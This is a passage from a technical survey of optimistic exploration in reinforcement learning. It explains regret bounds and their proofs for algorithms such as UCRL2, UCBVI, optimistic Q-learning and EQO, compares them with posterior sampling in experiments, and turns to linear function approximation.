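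The agent's final policy may also be poor in states it rarely visits. Some state-action pairs there can remain unknown for the whole run, and R-MAX still values them at Vmax. This hardly affects the value of the states the agent usually visits, so it adds few mistakes. But if someone moved the agent to one of those rare states, it would have to learn almost from scratch there. In the discounted case, E3 stops once it has found a good policy and outputs it, and Kearns and Singh guarantee that policy's performance only from the state where the agent stopped.

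## How much reward does optimistic learning cost, and could any method do better?

Regret includes the reward lost because an early mistake led to a worse state, which the mistake counts in the previous section leave out. Much of the theory limits this loss by splitting the agent's experience into K episodes of H steps each, or T = KH steps in total. The agent returns to a starting state after every episode, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, it can't lose more than H per episode. Its regret is the best possible value minus the value of the policy it followed, summed over all episodes.

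### From optimistic values to a sum of bonuses

Before each episode, an optimistic agent plans with its data and its bonuses. The result is a policy and an optimistic value, which is the total reward the agent expects from that policy. Most regret proofs then rest on two lines:

best value − actual value ≤ optimistic value − actual value

optimistic value − actual value ≈ sum of the bonuses on the pairs visited.

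The first line holds whenever the optimistic value is at least as high as the best value, which the bonuses ensure with high probability. This line removes the unknown best policy from the calculation.

The second line comes from comparing the two values one step at a time. The optimistic value of a state-action pair is its reward, plus its bonus, plus the average optimistic value of the next state under the estimated probabilities. The actual value is the reward plus the average actual value of the next state under the true probabilities. Their difference is therefore the bonus, plus the estimation error, plus the same kind of difference one step later. The bonus is large enough to cover the estimation error, so each step adds at most about two bonuses.

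Suppose an optimistic agent estimates that it will earn a total reward of 2.6 in a three-step episode, including bonuses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If its other estimates are exact, its policy earns 2.0 on average. The best policy can't earn more than 2.6 on average, so the agent's policy falls short of the best policy by at most 0.6, whatever that policy is.

The remaining step is to add up the bonuses over the agent's whole life. If the bonus on the n-th visit to a pair is 1/√n, then N visits to that pair add at most 2√N. For T visits in total, the sum is largest when the agent spreads them equally over all S × A pairs, which gives

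SA × 2√(T/(SA)) = 2√(SAT).

With 10 states, 4 actions and 100,000 steps spread evenly, each of the 40 state-action pairs gets 2,500 visits. The bonuses on one pair add up to at most 2 × √2,500 = 100, so the bonuses on all 40 add up to at most 4,000, or 0.04 per step. With 100 times as many steps, the total is only ten times as large, and the average falls to 0.004 per step. If the agent soon settles on ten of the pairs, the total for 100,000 steps is only about 2,000.

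Actual bonuses are larger than 1/√n because they must cover errors in values that can be as high as H. Multiplying the bonuses by H gives regret of H√(SAT), up to constants and logarithmic factors.

### UCRL2 and the diameter

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a harder setting in which the agent is never reset to a starting state. Their algorithm, UCRL2, uses the data to define a set of plausible MDPs, looks for the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. To search the set, it moves probability towards the best next states, as MBIE does.

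The agent keeps each policy until it has doubled its number of visits to some state-action pair. With 40 pairs, it uses at most about 700 policies in a million steps. This limit matters for the proof because each change of policy can add to the regret bound.

The amount it can add is at most the diameter D. This is the average number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another by the fastest policy, for the pair of states where this takes longest. A finite diameter means that the agent can always recover from a mistake. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

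34 × DS√(AT ln(T/δ)).

D plays the same role here as H does in episodes. An agent in a worse state can reach a better one in at most D steps on average, missing at most D units of reward on the way. The values of any two states therefore differ by at most D, which limits how much reward the agent can lose through an error in the estimated probabilities.

The constant makes the bound very loose. With 10 states, 4 actions, D = 10 and δ = 0.05, the agent has to take about 1.1 billion steps before the bound falls below T, the most it could lose. Even so, the bound grows more slowly with T than those from older proofs. Jaksch and colleagues point out that the bounds for E3 and R-MAX depend on 1/ε³. An agent that needs 1/ε³ steps to bring its average loss down to ε has an average loss of about T^(−1/3) after T steps, and so a regret of about T^(2/3).

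"Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning" also proves that for any algorithm, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D where its expected regret after T steps is at least 0.015√(DSAT), provided that S, A, D and T are large enough. UCRL2's regret bound is larger by a factor of √(DS), ignoring constants and logarithms. A later optimistic algorithm closed that gap, up to logarithmic factors.

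### UCBVI and the lower bound for episodes

*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) presents upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI), an algorithm that reaches the best possible rate for episodes. The agent works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step, it adds a bonus to the estimated value of every state-action pair and caps the result at H. The method resembles MBIE-EB, but the bonuses and the proof are more precise.

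UCBVI with a simple bonus proportional to H/√n has regret of about H√(SAT) once T is large. UCRL2's regret has a factor of S instead of √S because it must allow for errors in all S next-state probabilities. UCBVI only needs an accurate average of the next state's value, which is a single number.

The agent computes its optimistic values from the same data as its estimated probabilities, and the usual inequalities for averages don't apply when the two depend on each other. MoR-MAX dealt with a similar problem by collecting fresh data. Azar and colleagues instead apply these inequalities to the true optimal values, which don't depend on the data, and show that the remaining correction is small.

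The second bonus depends on how much the next state's value varies. This variance can be as high as about H² on a single step, but the variances along an episode add up to the variance of its total reward. Because the total reward lies between 0 and H, its variance is at most H², so the average per step is at most H. The typical bonus is then about √H/√n instead of H/√n, and the regret falls to about √(HSAT).

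No algorithm can improve on this rate in general. To see why, suppose each episode starts in one of S states, and the agent's first choice determines whether it earns 1 or 0 on every later step. This amounts to S separate bandit problems with payoffs of about H or 0, each repeated K/S times. A bandit problem with A actions has a worst-case regret of about √(AK/S) over that many trials when payoffs are between 0 and 1. The total is therefore about

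S × H × √(AK/S) = H√(SAK) = √(HSAT).

The match holds only for long runs, because UCBVI's full bound also includes a term equal to 2,500H²S²A times a squared logarithm. With 10 states, 4 actions, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, this term keeps the bound above T until the agent has taken about 140 billion steps.

### Q-learning with a bonus

UCBVI stores a model with up to S²A transition probabilities. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) showed that an agent can do nearly as well without a model. In the paper's setting, the transition probabilities can differ at each step of the episode, so the agent keeps a separate value estimate for each state-action pair at each step. All estimates start at H, and the agent always chooses the action with the highest estimate. It uses the ordinary Q-learning update but adds a bonus to each target, proportional to √(H³/t) on the t-th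 visit.

The learning rate also has to change. The usual rate of 1/t gives every past update the same weight, including early ones that used very inaccurate values for the next state. Jin and colleagues use (H + 1)/(H + t) instead. For H = 10, this gives the first 50 of 100 updates less than 0.1% of the total weight, compared with half under the usual rate. They call this choice essential, because earlier results with a rate of 1/t needed a number of samples that grew exponentially with H.

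The simple bonus gives regret of about H²√(SAT), and a bonus based on variance reduces this by a factor of √H. The lower bound is also higher in this setting, because a state with different transition probabilities at each of H steps is like H separate states.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its figures are for 10 states, 4 actions, H = D = 10 and a million steps, so the agent could lose at most a million units of reward.

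| Algorithm | Setting | Regret bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | No episodes | DS√(AT) = 200,000 | √(DSAT) = 20,000 |
| UCBVI, simple bonus | Episodes, same probabilities at every step | H√(SAT) = 63,000 | √(HSAT) = 20,000 |
| UCBVI, variance bonus | Episodes, same probabilities at every step | √(HSAT) = 20,000 | √(HSAT) = 20,000 |
| Q-learning, simple bonus | Episodes, probabilities may differ by step | H²√(SAT) = 632,000 | H√(SAT) = 63,000 |
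| Q-learning, variance bonus | Episodes, probabilities may differ by step | √(H³SAT) = 200,000 | H√(SAT) = 63,000 |

Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration can do far worse. Jin and colleagues show that if its estimates start at zero, its regret on some problems grows in proportion to T for about A^(H/2) steps. With 4 actions and episodes of 40 steps, that is about a trillion steps.

### When reward gaps keep regret logarithmic

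All these bounds grow as √T because they cover the worst MDP for each value of T. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019) proved in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* that for a fixed episodic MDP, the regret of optimistic algorithms can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T, as UCB1's does in bandit problems.

The gap of an action in a state is the value lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. An action is either optimal, with no gap, or costs at least the smallest gap g. Once the bonuses are well below g, they can no longer make a worse action look best, so the proof can ignore them. A bonus of c/√n stays above g only for the first c²/g² visits, and over those visits the bonuses add up to at most

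2c × (c/g) = 2c²/g.

With c = 10 and g = 0.5, only the first 400 visits count, and they add at most 400 to the sum however long the agent runs. The bound still grows slowly with T because c² must include a factor of ln T to keep the estimates optimistic.

Jaksch and colleagues had already proved a logarithmic bound for UCRL2, but it depends on the gap in average reward between the best policy and the second best. That gap can be tiny even if every wrong action loses a lot of reward. Suppose the two policies differ only in one state, which the agent visits once in 1,000 steps, and the wrong action there loses 0.5 reward. The gap is then 0.0005 per step, and the main term of the bound is a thousand times larger than it would be for a gap of 0.5. Simchowitz and Jamieson's bound depends mostly on the gaps of individual actions and doesn't depend on the diameter.

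However, their bound also contains a term for the smallest gap in the MDP, which can be larger than the rest of the bound. They prove that the recent optimistic algorithms, including their own, can't avoid regret of this kind. So an algorithm can match the worst-case lower bound without being the best possible for every MDP.

### Plausible models and bonuses are equivalent

UCRL2 looks for the most favourable plausible model, while UCBVI adds bonuses to values. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Pike-Burke, 2020) shows that, for a broad range of definitions of "plausible", every algorithm that searches for a favourable model is equivalent to one that adds bonuses. The equivalent bonus is the most that any plausible transition probabilities could raise the average value of the next state above its current estimate.

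In the earlier MBIE example, moving probability from the worst next state to the best raised the average value from 6.8 to 8.3. An agent that kept the observed probabilities and added a bonus of 1.5 would get the same value for that pair.

This equivalence lets Neu and Pike-Burke's method combine a simple proof with fast planning. The set of models makes it easier to prove that the estimates are optimistic, since one only has to show that the set probably contains the true probabilities. With bonuses, the agent can plan almost as if it knew the MDP.

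Its bounds are a factor of √S higher than the best ones, though, because the set still has to allow for errors in all the probabilities. The paper suggests that one could also turn UCBVI's bonus into a set of plausible models. But that set would depend on the agent's own optimistic values, which would bring back the complication that made UCBVI's proof difficult.

### Estimates that can be slightly too low

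The two-line argument requires the optimistic value to be at least as high as the best value. *Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Optimism* (Lee and Oh, 2025) shows that it can be slightly lower. Its algorithm, EQO, plans like UCBVI but uses a bonus of c/n, where c is the same for every pair, so the agent doesn't need to estimate variances.

Lee and Oh prove that, with high probability,

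estimated value + 1.5λH ≥ best value,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines c. They split the possible error in the average value of the next state into two parts. One is proportional to H/(λn), and the bonus covers it. The other is proportional to λ/H times the variance of the next state's value, and the bonus ignores it. Since the variances over an episode add up to at most about H², the ignored parts add up to only about λH.

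A smaller λ makes the estimates more accurate but requires larger bonuses. Up to constants and logarithms, the ignored errors reduce total reward by λHK over K episodes, and the bonuses reduce it by HSA/λ. The two losses are equal when λ = √(SA/K), and their total is then about H√(SAK), which is the lower bound. With 40 state-action pairs and 100,000 episodes, λ is 0.02, so the estimates can be too low by about 3% of H.

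Like optimistic initial values, EQO's bonus wears off faster than the agent's uncertainty. This does no serious harm because c grows roughly as √K, where K is the planned number of episodes. The bonus becomes smaller than the typical error only after about K/(SA) visits to a state-action pair, and by then the error is small enough to keep the regret within the bound. If the agent doesn't know K, it can increase c each time the number of episodes doubles.

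EQO's bound also becomes useful sooner than UCBVI's. In the example where UCBVI's bound stayed above T for about 140 billion steps, EQO's bound falls below T after about 600 million. When ε is small, a different choice of c also brings EQO close to the lower bound on the number of episodes in which the agent's policy is more than ε below the optimum.

Lee and Oh's review of earlier work includes a 2024 algorithm by Zihan Zhang and colleagues for episodes where the probabilities may differ by step. Its bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors for any number of episodes, so it has no long initial period in which the guarantee is weaker. Lee and Oh also credit a 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues with the first model-free algorithm to reach the best rate in that setting. That algorithm removed the extra √H from Q-learning's bound.

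### How likely is a very bad run?

A typical regret guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ and doesn't limit the regret in the remaining runs. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, bound the probability of every level of regret above a certain baseline. They study a version of UCBVI that enlarges the bonuses by replacing the usual logarithm with a term proportional to K^α. The designer chooses α between 0 and 1.

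Leaving out factors of S, A, H and the smallest gap, the probability that regret exceeds x is at most about

- e^(−x²/K) for x between the baseline and about K^((1 + α)/2)
- e^(−K^α) for larger x.

The first rate comes from ordinary randomness in the states the agent visits, which is rapidly less likely to cause a loss the larger that loss is. The second comes from runs where the data are so misleading that the estimates stop being optimistic. Larger bonuses make those runs rarer, but they also make the agent explore more in every run, so its expected regret may grow as K^α instead of ln K. With K = 10,000 episodes and α = 0.5, K^α is 100, while ln K is about 9.

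Khodadadian and Moharrami prove similar results for optimistic Q-learning and for a version of UCBVI that doesn't need to know K. All their results require a positive gap between optimal and other actions, and the baseline is inversely proportional to the smallest gap. With 10 states, 4 actions, H = 10, α = 0.5 and a gap of 1, the baseline in their theorem for UCBVI exceeds the maximum possible regret until the agent has completed about 260 billion episodes. The results show how the risk of a bad run depends on the bonus, but they don't give useful probabilities for runs of ordinary length.

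### Is optimism necessary?

Azar and colleagues noted in 2017 that almost all reinforcement learning algorithms with polynomial bounds on sample complexity relied on optimism. They described posterior sampling as the main alternative. In this method, the agent draws one model of the environment at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that model during the next episode. A single draw may be too pessimistic, so the first line of the regret argument can fail.

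Ian Osband, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved a regret bound for posterior sampling in 2013 by replacing that line with an equality. If the agent's prior beliefs are correct, the sampled MDP and the true MDP have the same probability distribution given the agent's data, so their best values are equal on average. The rest of the proof again uses the fact that estimates improve with each visit. This bounds Bayesian regret, which is an average over all the environments the agent considers possible. The bounds for UCRL2 and UCBVI are stronger in this respect because they hold for every environment.

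Shipra Agrawal and Randy Jia proved a bound that holds for every environment in 2017, but their method is partly optimistic because it draws several samples and uses the most favourable. Azar and colleagues report that the bound grows as √S, while Jin and colleagues report that it grows at least as fast as S.

In 2019, Russo proved a worst-case bound for randomised value functions, another method that Neu and Pike-Burke list as non-optimistic. The agent adds random noise to its data before it estimates values, then chooses greedily. The noise is larger where the agent has little data, so a rarely tried action will sometimes look better than it is, which leads the agent to try it.

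Optimism is also unnecessary if the agent has a simulator that lets it try any state-action pair at any time. Jin and colleagues point out that trying all pairs equally often is then enough to find a good policy as efficiently as possible.

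## Does optimism beat random exploration and posterior sampling in experiments?

Optimism usually beats random exploration in experiments, often by a wide margin. Its record against posterior sampling is mixed. Posterior sampling easily beat the optimistic algorithm UCRL2, but simpler optimistic methods with smaller bonuses have matched or beaten posterior sampling on several small problems. These tests use bandit problems, or MDPs small enough for the agent to keep a separate estimate for every state-action pair.

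### Ten actions with high starting values

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, tests optimistic initial values on bandit problems with ten actions. Each action's true average reward is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and individual rewards vary around that average with the same standard deviation. Both agents move an action's estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward it gives. One agent starts every estimate at 5 and always picks the action with the highest estimate, while the other starts every estimate at 0 and picks a random action on a tenth of its steps.

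Rewards rarely reach 5, so almost every trial lowers an estimate, and the optimistic agent tries all ten actions several times before settling on one. It earns less than the epsilon-greedy agent at first because it explores more, but it earns more later because it gradually stops exploring. The epsilon-greedy agent keeps exploring, so in the long run it can't choose the best action on more than 91% of its steps.

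The starting value's contribution to an estimate shrinks by a tenth with each trial, and after 44 trials it is below 0.05. From then on, the agent is greedy. If a neglected action later becomes the best one, nothing prompts the agent to try it again, just as Sutton's maze agent without a bonus never found the new shortcut. The epsilon-greedy agent would eventually find the better action.

### How many trials should R-MAX make?

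People usually set R-MAX's threshold m between 10 and 20, as Zhang, Tang and Yao reported, although its guarantee requires more trials in larger problems.

SixArms, one of the problems on which Strehl and Littman compared exploration methods, shows why this can be too few. In a central state, the agent chooses among six slot machines. A win takes it to a state where it can collect a reward on every step. One machine always wins but leads to a reward of 50 per step, while another wins 1% of the time and leads to 6,000.

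With m = 20, R-MAX has only an 18% chance of winning on the best machine before it starts treating that machine as one that never pays. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 300 trials. But trying each of the 42 state-action pairs 300 times would take at least 12,600 steps, and the runs lasted only 5,000.

The guarantee requires far more trials than that. Rao and Whiteson (2012), in *V-MAX*, give a formula for m, the number of trials required for each state-action pair. Ignoring constants, it comes to about 550,000 in SixArms for 95% confidence and an error of at most a tenth of the maximum value.

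RiverSwim is an easier problem with six states. Swimming downstream always works, but swimming upstream succeeds only 30% of the time. The agent can earn 5 per step at the bottom of the river or 10,000 at the top. The table shows the average total reward over 5,000 steps in 1,000 runs, with each method's parameters tuned to the problem. Szita and Lőrincz took the first four rows from Strehl and Littman's work and added results for their own method, the optimistic initial model, which uses the imaginary "Garden of Eden" state.

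| Method | RiverSwim (millions) | SixArms (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| E3 | 3.02 | 1.6 |
| R-MAX | 3.01 | 2.8 |
| MBIE | 3.17 | 9.2 |
| MBIE-EB | 3.09 | 9.5 |
| Optimistic initial model | 3.20 | 10.0 |

In SixArms, the three methods that use their data from the first trial onward earned more than three times as much as R-MAX. The differences among those three are within the margin of error. In RiverSwim, the best method earned only about 6% more than the worst.

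An algorithm with a better bound doesn't necessarily perform better in experiments. Strehl and Littman note that delayed Q-learning had the best bound in terms of the numbers of states and actions, but that both versions of MBIE greatly outperform it in practice.

### Using the data before the m-th trial

V-MAX changes R-MAX so that it no longer wastes its early data. After n of the m trials, it values a pair at

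(n/m) × estimate from the data + (1 − n/m) × Vmax.

After n of an action's m trials, V-MAX treats only the remaining m − n as if they would bring the maximum value. Suppose a problem has one state and two actions, one that always gives the maximum reward and one that never gives any. V-MAX tries the bad action at most once, while R-MAX tries it m times. Rao and Whiteson prove the same bound on mistakes for V-MAX as for R-MAX.

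Each algorithm ran 1,000 times for 25,000 steps. In SixArms, V-MAX earned far more than R-MAX and about as much as MBIE. MoR-MAX did worst, although it has the strongest bound of the four. It keeps collecting new batches of m trials, and a single batch without a win can lead it to estimate that a machine never pays out. Avoiding this requires a larger m, which means more exploration at the start.

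Rao and Whiteson also designed a problem called Anchor to test whether modest rewards would keep MBIE from finding a larger one. In three of its four states, the agent can collect a steady reward by staying put. Only one action in those states gives no reward, and it is the only way to reach the fourth state, which gives a reward of 100 per step. That action rarely succeeds. V-MAX clearly beat MBIE on Anchor. Its results also hardly changed with m once m was large enough, whereas MBIE needed careful tuning on both problems.

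### Mazes with tempting wrong goals

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) warns that random exploration can be wasteful even in a simple bandit problem and can fail completely in more complicated ones. Szita and Lőrincz's maze experiment is a clear example of such a failure. Each maze had 50 × 50 squares, with a reward of 1,000 in the corner opposite the start and 500 in each of the other two corners. A fifth of the squares were blocked, and another fifth carried a penalty. One action in ten had a random result.

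Each method learned for 100,000 steps in 20 different mazes. All used prioritized sweeping to plan, so they differed mainly in how they explored. The table shows how many runs found a policy that earned 95% or 99.8% of the maximum reward, and the average number of steps those runs needed.

| Exploration method | Reached 95% | Reached 99.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.2 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
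| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.4 | 4 of 20 (43,000 steps) | 4 of 20 (68,000 steps) |
| Bonus for pairs not tried recently | 19 of 20 (27,000 steps) | 9 of 20 (69,000 steps) |
| Bonus for pairs seldom tried | 20 of 20 (24,000 steps) | 10 of 20 (66,000 steps) |
| An early version of MBIE | 20 of 20 (25,000 steps) | 18 of 20 (66,000 steps) |
| Optimistic initial model | 20 of 20 (19,000 steps) | 20 of 20 (31,000 steps) |

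The directed methods all nearly always found a good policy, while epsilon-greedy exploration usually failed, even when it took random actions on 40% of steps. Choosing among the directed methods mostly affected the last few per cent of reward.

### How posterior sampling works

Posterior sampling is the main alternative to optimism. W. R. Thompson proposed it in 1933, and in bandit problems it is also called Thompson sampling. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's possible success rates. At each step, it draws one rate from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. An action with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw even after poor results.

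The two actions from the first section have success rates of 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose the agent starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, and the first trial of the 0.6 action fails while that of the 0.5 action succeeds. A greedy agent would never try the 0.6 action again. Posterior sampling chooses it on the next step with probability 1/6, and the probability of choosing it never reaches zero.

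Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) explain in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* that bandit researchers largely neglected posterior sampling until experiments showed how well it worked. In one of these studies, Olivier Chapelle and Lihong Li (2011) tested it on a simulated problem and on choosing display advertisements and news articles. It was among the best methods in every test and sometimes clearly beat upper confidence bounds.

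Malcolm Strens extended the method to MDPs in 2000. His agent draws a complete MDP once per episode. If it drew a new one on every step, it could keep changing direction and never reach a distant state.

Osband and colleagues proved that the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling is at most about HS√(AT) for any prior. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) improves this bound to H√(SAT) for a common type of prior. It also proves, more generally, that if the usual kind of proof gives an optimistic algorithm a regret bound, the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling is at most about twice that bound. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) had already shown that proofs for upper confidence bounds carry over to posterior sampling in this way.

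### Early comparisons with optimism

Szita and Lőrincz included Strens's method in tests on three small problems:

- Chain has five states in a row. One action moves the agent forward and the other returns it to the start, where it receives a small reward. The far end gives a larger one.
- Loop has two loops that share a starting state. The second pays twice as much as the first, but one of the actions there sends the agent back to the start.
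- FlagMaze is a small maze with three flags. When the agent reaches the goal, its reward is the number of flags it has collected.

The table shows the average reward in the first and eighth phases of learning. A phase lasted 20,000 steps in FlagMaze and 1,000 in the other two problems.

| Method | Chain | Loop | FlagMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, epsilon-greedy | 1,519, then 1,602 | 337, then 399 | 655, then 1,147 |
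| Optimistic initial model | 3,510, then 3,643 | 393, then 400 | 1,133, then 1,171 |
| Posterior sampling | 3,158, then 3,643 | 377, then 399 | 750, then 1,864 |
| Best policy | 3,677 | 400 | about 1,890 |

The optimistic agent learned fastest on all three problems, but in FlagMaze it stopped improving at about 62% of the best possible reward, while posterior sampling almost reached the maximum. Posterior sampling had some help, because Strens told the agent which states could follow each state.

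The optimistic agent may have failed in FlagMaze because it wasn't optimistic enough. Szita and Lőrincz set the reward in the Garden of Eden to 0.005 per step for this problem, although each flag was worth 1. Their proof requires the imaginary reward to be much higher than any real one.

Osband and colleagues then compared posterior sampling with UCRL2 on a version of RiverSwim and on random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions. The table gives the average regret over 10,000 steps in 20 simulations.

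| Problem | Posterior sampling | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, episodes of 20 steps | 69 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random MDPs, episodes of 20 steps | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random MDPs, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 |

The random MDPs favoured posterior sampling because they came from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. Posterior sampling did not have this advantage in RiverSwim, but UCRL2's regret there was still 18 to 34 times as high as posterior sampling's.

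### Why separate intervals add up to too much optimism

Osband and Van Roy trace UCRL2's poor results to how it builds its set of plausible models. The algorithm computes a separate interval for each state-action pair and then uses the most favorable values from all of them at once. Each value may be plausible alone, but they are very unlikely to all be correct together.

Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and the average reward across these states is 0.5. After 10,000 episodes, the agent has visited each state about 100 times, so its estimate of each state's reward might be wrong by about 0.1. An agent that raises all 100 estimates by 0.1 values the action at 0.6. But some estimates are too high and others too low, so most of the errors cancel. The typical error in the average is 0.1/√100 = 0.01, which makes the 0.1 increase ten times too large.

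The same thing happens over time. If the agent adds an allowance for error at each of H steps, the total allowance grows in proportion to H, while the sum of independent errors would grow only as √H. In Osband and Van Roy's geometric description, the values that are plausible together form an ellipse, but separate intervals form a rectangle around it, and an optimistic agent always plans for the most favourable corner.

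An optimistic agent could search the ellipse instead, but the search may take too much computation. In some bandit problems where rewards depend on many features, it is NP-hard. Osband and Van Roy therefore suspect that an optimistic algorithm that matched posterior sampling's data efficiency would be too slow to use. Posterior sampling needs only one draw from the agent's beliefs and one round of planning.

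They tested the effect on chains of up to 100 states, where only a policy of always moving right earned any reward on average. Each episode had as many steps as the chain had states, N. They measured how many episodes each algorithm needed before its average regret fell to 0.1. This number grew roughly as N⁵ for UCRL2 and N³ for posterior sampling, so doubling the length of the chain multiplied the episodes needed by about 32 for UCRL2 and 8 for posterior sampling. Posterior sampling found the best policy in every run.

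Osband and Van Roy tried shrinking the intervals in several optimistic algorithms to as little as 1% of their usual width. This sometimes helped, but it didn't change how quickly learning time grew with N. With the narrowest intervals, some runs never found the best policy.

### Tighter bonuses and worst-case guarantees

UCBVI, which Osband helped to develop, answered part of this criticism in 2017 by reaching the best possible worst-case rate with little computation.

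But Lee and Oh report that many algorithms with the best possible regret rate do worse in experiments than UCRL2, which has a weaker bound. The bonuses in these algorithms have to protect against worst cases that seldom occur, and their constants and extra terms are large.

Lee and Oh also question whether comparisons with posterior sampling are fair, because an informative prior gives the agent knowledge that an algorithm with a worst-case guarantee is not allowed to use. They point to a related method that adds random noise to the agent's data. Getting a worst-case guarantee for this method requires increasing the noise by a factor of HSA, but the version with less noise usually works much better. For a RiverSwim problem with 40 states, 2 actions and 160 steps per episode, that factor is 12,800. UCRL2 may therefore do worse partly because it is designed to meet a stronger guarantee than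 posterior sampling.

Lee and Oh tested their own algorithm, EQO, on RiverSwim problems with 10 to 40 states. They ran six optimistic algorithms for 100,000 episodes, setting each algorithm's parameters to the values its theory required. EQO had the lowest regret, and its lead grew with the number of states. With 40 states, it was the only one that learned the problem in the time available. It also took less than a third of UCRL2's computing time. They left out posterior sampling because no theory specifies which prior it should use there.

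On a deterministic problem that rewards only the last action of an episode, an earlier optimistic algorithm called ORLC had lower regret than EQO when both used their theoretical settings. EQO had the lowest regret after Lee and Oh tuned its single parameter, but they didn't tune ORLC, whose bonuses have at least twenty terms.

They did include posterior sampling in two larger tests, where they tuned every algorithm. One was a simplified version of the Atari game *Freeway* with 198 states, and the other was KeyCorridor, a grid puzzle with 169 states. EQO was competitive with the other algorithms on both in runs of 5,000 episodes.

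### When reward estimates are unreliable

An exploration bonus has another weakness, which Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, try to remove. The agent normally adds the bonus to its estimated reward, even when it has so little data that the estimate means almost nothing. EUBRL instead plans with a reward of

(1 − p) × estimated reward + p × uncertainty,

where p is high for unfamiliar pairs and falls as the agent collects data. With p = 0.8, the estimated reward has a weight of only 20%. The agent measures uncertainty by how much the models it still considers plausible disagree.

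Ma and Lee tested the method on Chain and Loop again. The table shows the average reward over 1,000 steps.

| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian estimates with no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
| R-MAX | 3,090 | 394 |
| Posterior sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| MBIE-EB | 3,462 | not tested |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

EUBRL beat posterior sampling on both problems, but its lead over MBIE-EB, an algorithm from 2008, is smaller than the margin of error. In Szita and Lőrincz's tests, the optimistic initial model scored 3,510 and 393 over the same number of steps. The posterior sampling scores match those in their 2008 table, so they probably come from Strens's original experiments.

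The methods differed more clearly on larger problems. In DeepSea, the agent crosses an N × N grid and finds the main reward only if it moves right on every step, although each move to the right carries a small penalty. Most methods solved the deterministic version, but posterior sampling did worse as the grid grew, which is surprising given its success on Osband and Van Roy's chains. Ma and Lee suspect that it draws new models too often, so it keeps exploring when it has nearly found the best policy. In a version with random rewards and movements, EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved the task in every run.

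They also designed LazyChain, where the agent starts in the middle of a row of states and loses some reward with every move. The reward at the left end only just offsets the losses from getting there, while the reward at the right end more than offsets them. The agent can avoid all losses by doing nothing, but it has to accept some to discover that moving right is worthwhile. EUBRL solved this problem more reliably and in fewer steps than the other methods.

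However, EUBRL depends on its prior. Ma and Lee prove that in a problem with two actions, an agent that starts out confident but wrong can be very likely to keep choosing the worse action indefinitely, because its uncertainty is too low to make it try the better one again.

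## Can optimism work when there are too many states to visit?

So far, every agent has kept a separate estimate for each state-action pair, and its guarantee weakens as the number of pairs grows. Most realistic problems have far too many pairs for this approach. A black-and-white image of only 10 × 10 pixels has 2^100 (about 10^30) possible forms. An agent that had seen a billion new images every second since the Big Bang would have seen about one in 3,000 of them.

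Optimism can even do harm here. If the agent treats every image as a new state, it assumes each one has the highest possible value, so it keeps looking for new images and never uses what it has learned. A better algorithm alone can't fix this, because the lower bounds on regret also grow with the number of states. The agent has to generalise, so that it learns something about other state-action pairs from each one it tries.

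### Covering features instead of pairs

Suppose the commuter with a thousand possible routes assumes that a journey takes a fixed time for walking, plus so many minutes per stop and so many per change. She then has three numbers to learn instead of a thousand. After a few varied journeys, she can predict the time for a route she has never taken. The journeys must vary because if every route she has tried had one change, she can't tell how much of the time was due to the change and how much to the walking.

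Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, applied this idea to MDPs. In a linear MDP, a known list of d numbers, the features φ(s, a), describes each state-action pair. The rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features:

R(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ and P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′).

Under this assumption, the value of every policy is also a weighted sum of the features. So although the agent doesn't know the weights θ and μ, it only has to learn d weights for each step of the episode.

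Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, plans backwards from the last step, as UCBVI does. At each step it fits the weights to all past data by least squares, adds a bonus to every estimate and caps the result at H, the length of the episode. The bonus is

β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), where Λ = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over the pairs tried so far at that step.

Here β sets the size of the bonus, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The matrix Λ records how much data the agent has in each direction of feature space. Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of trials in the direction φ. If we call this number m, the bonus is β/√m, which has the same form as the bonus in a problem with few states.

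For example, suppose there are two features and λ = 1. The agent has tried 99 pairs with features (1, 0) and three with features (0, 1), counting repeats.

| Features of the pair | Actual trials | Effective trials | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 99 | 100 | 0.10β |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.50β |
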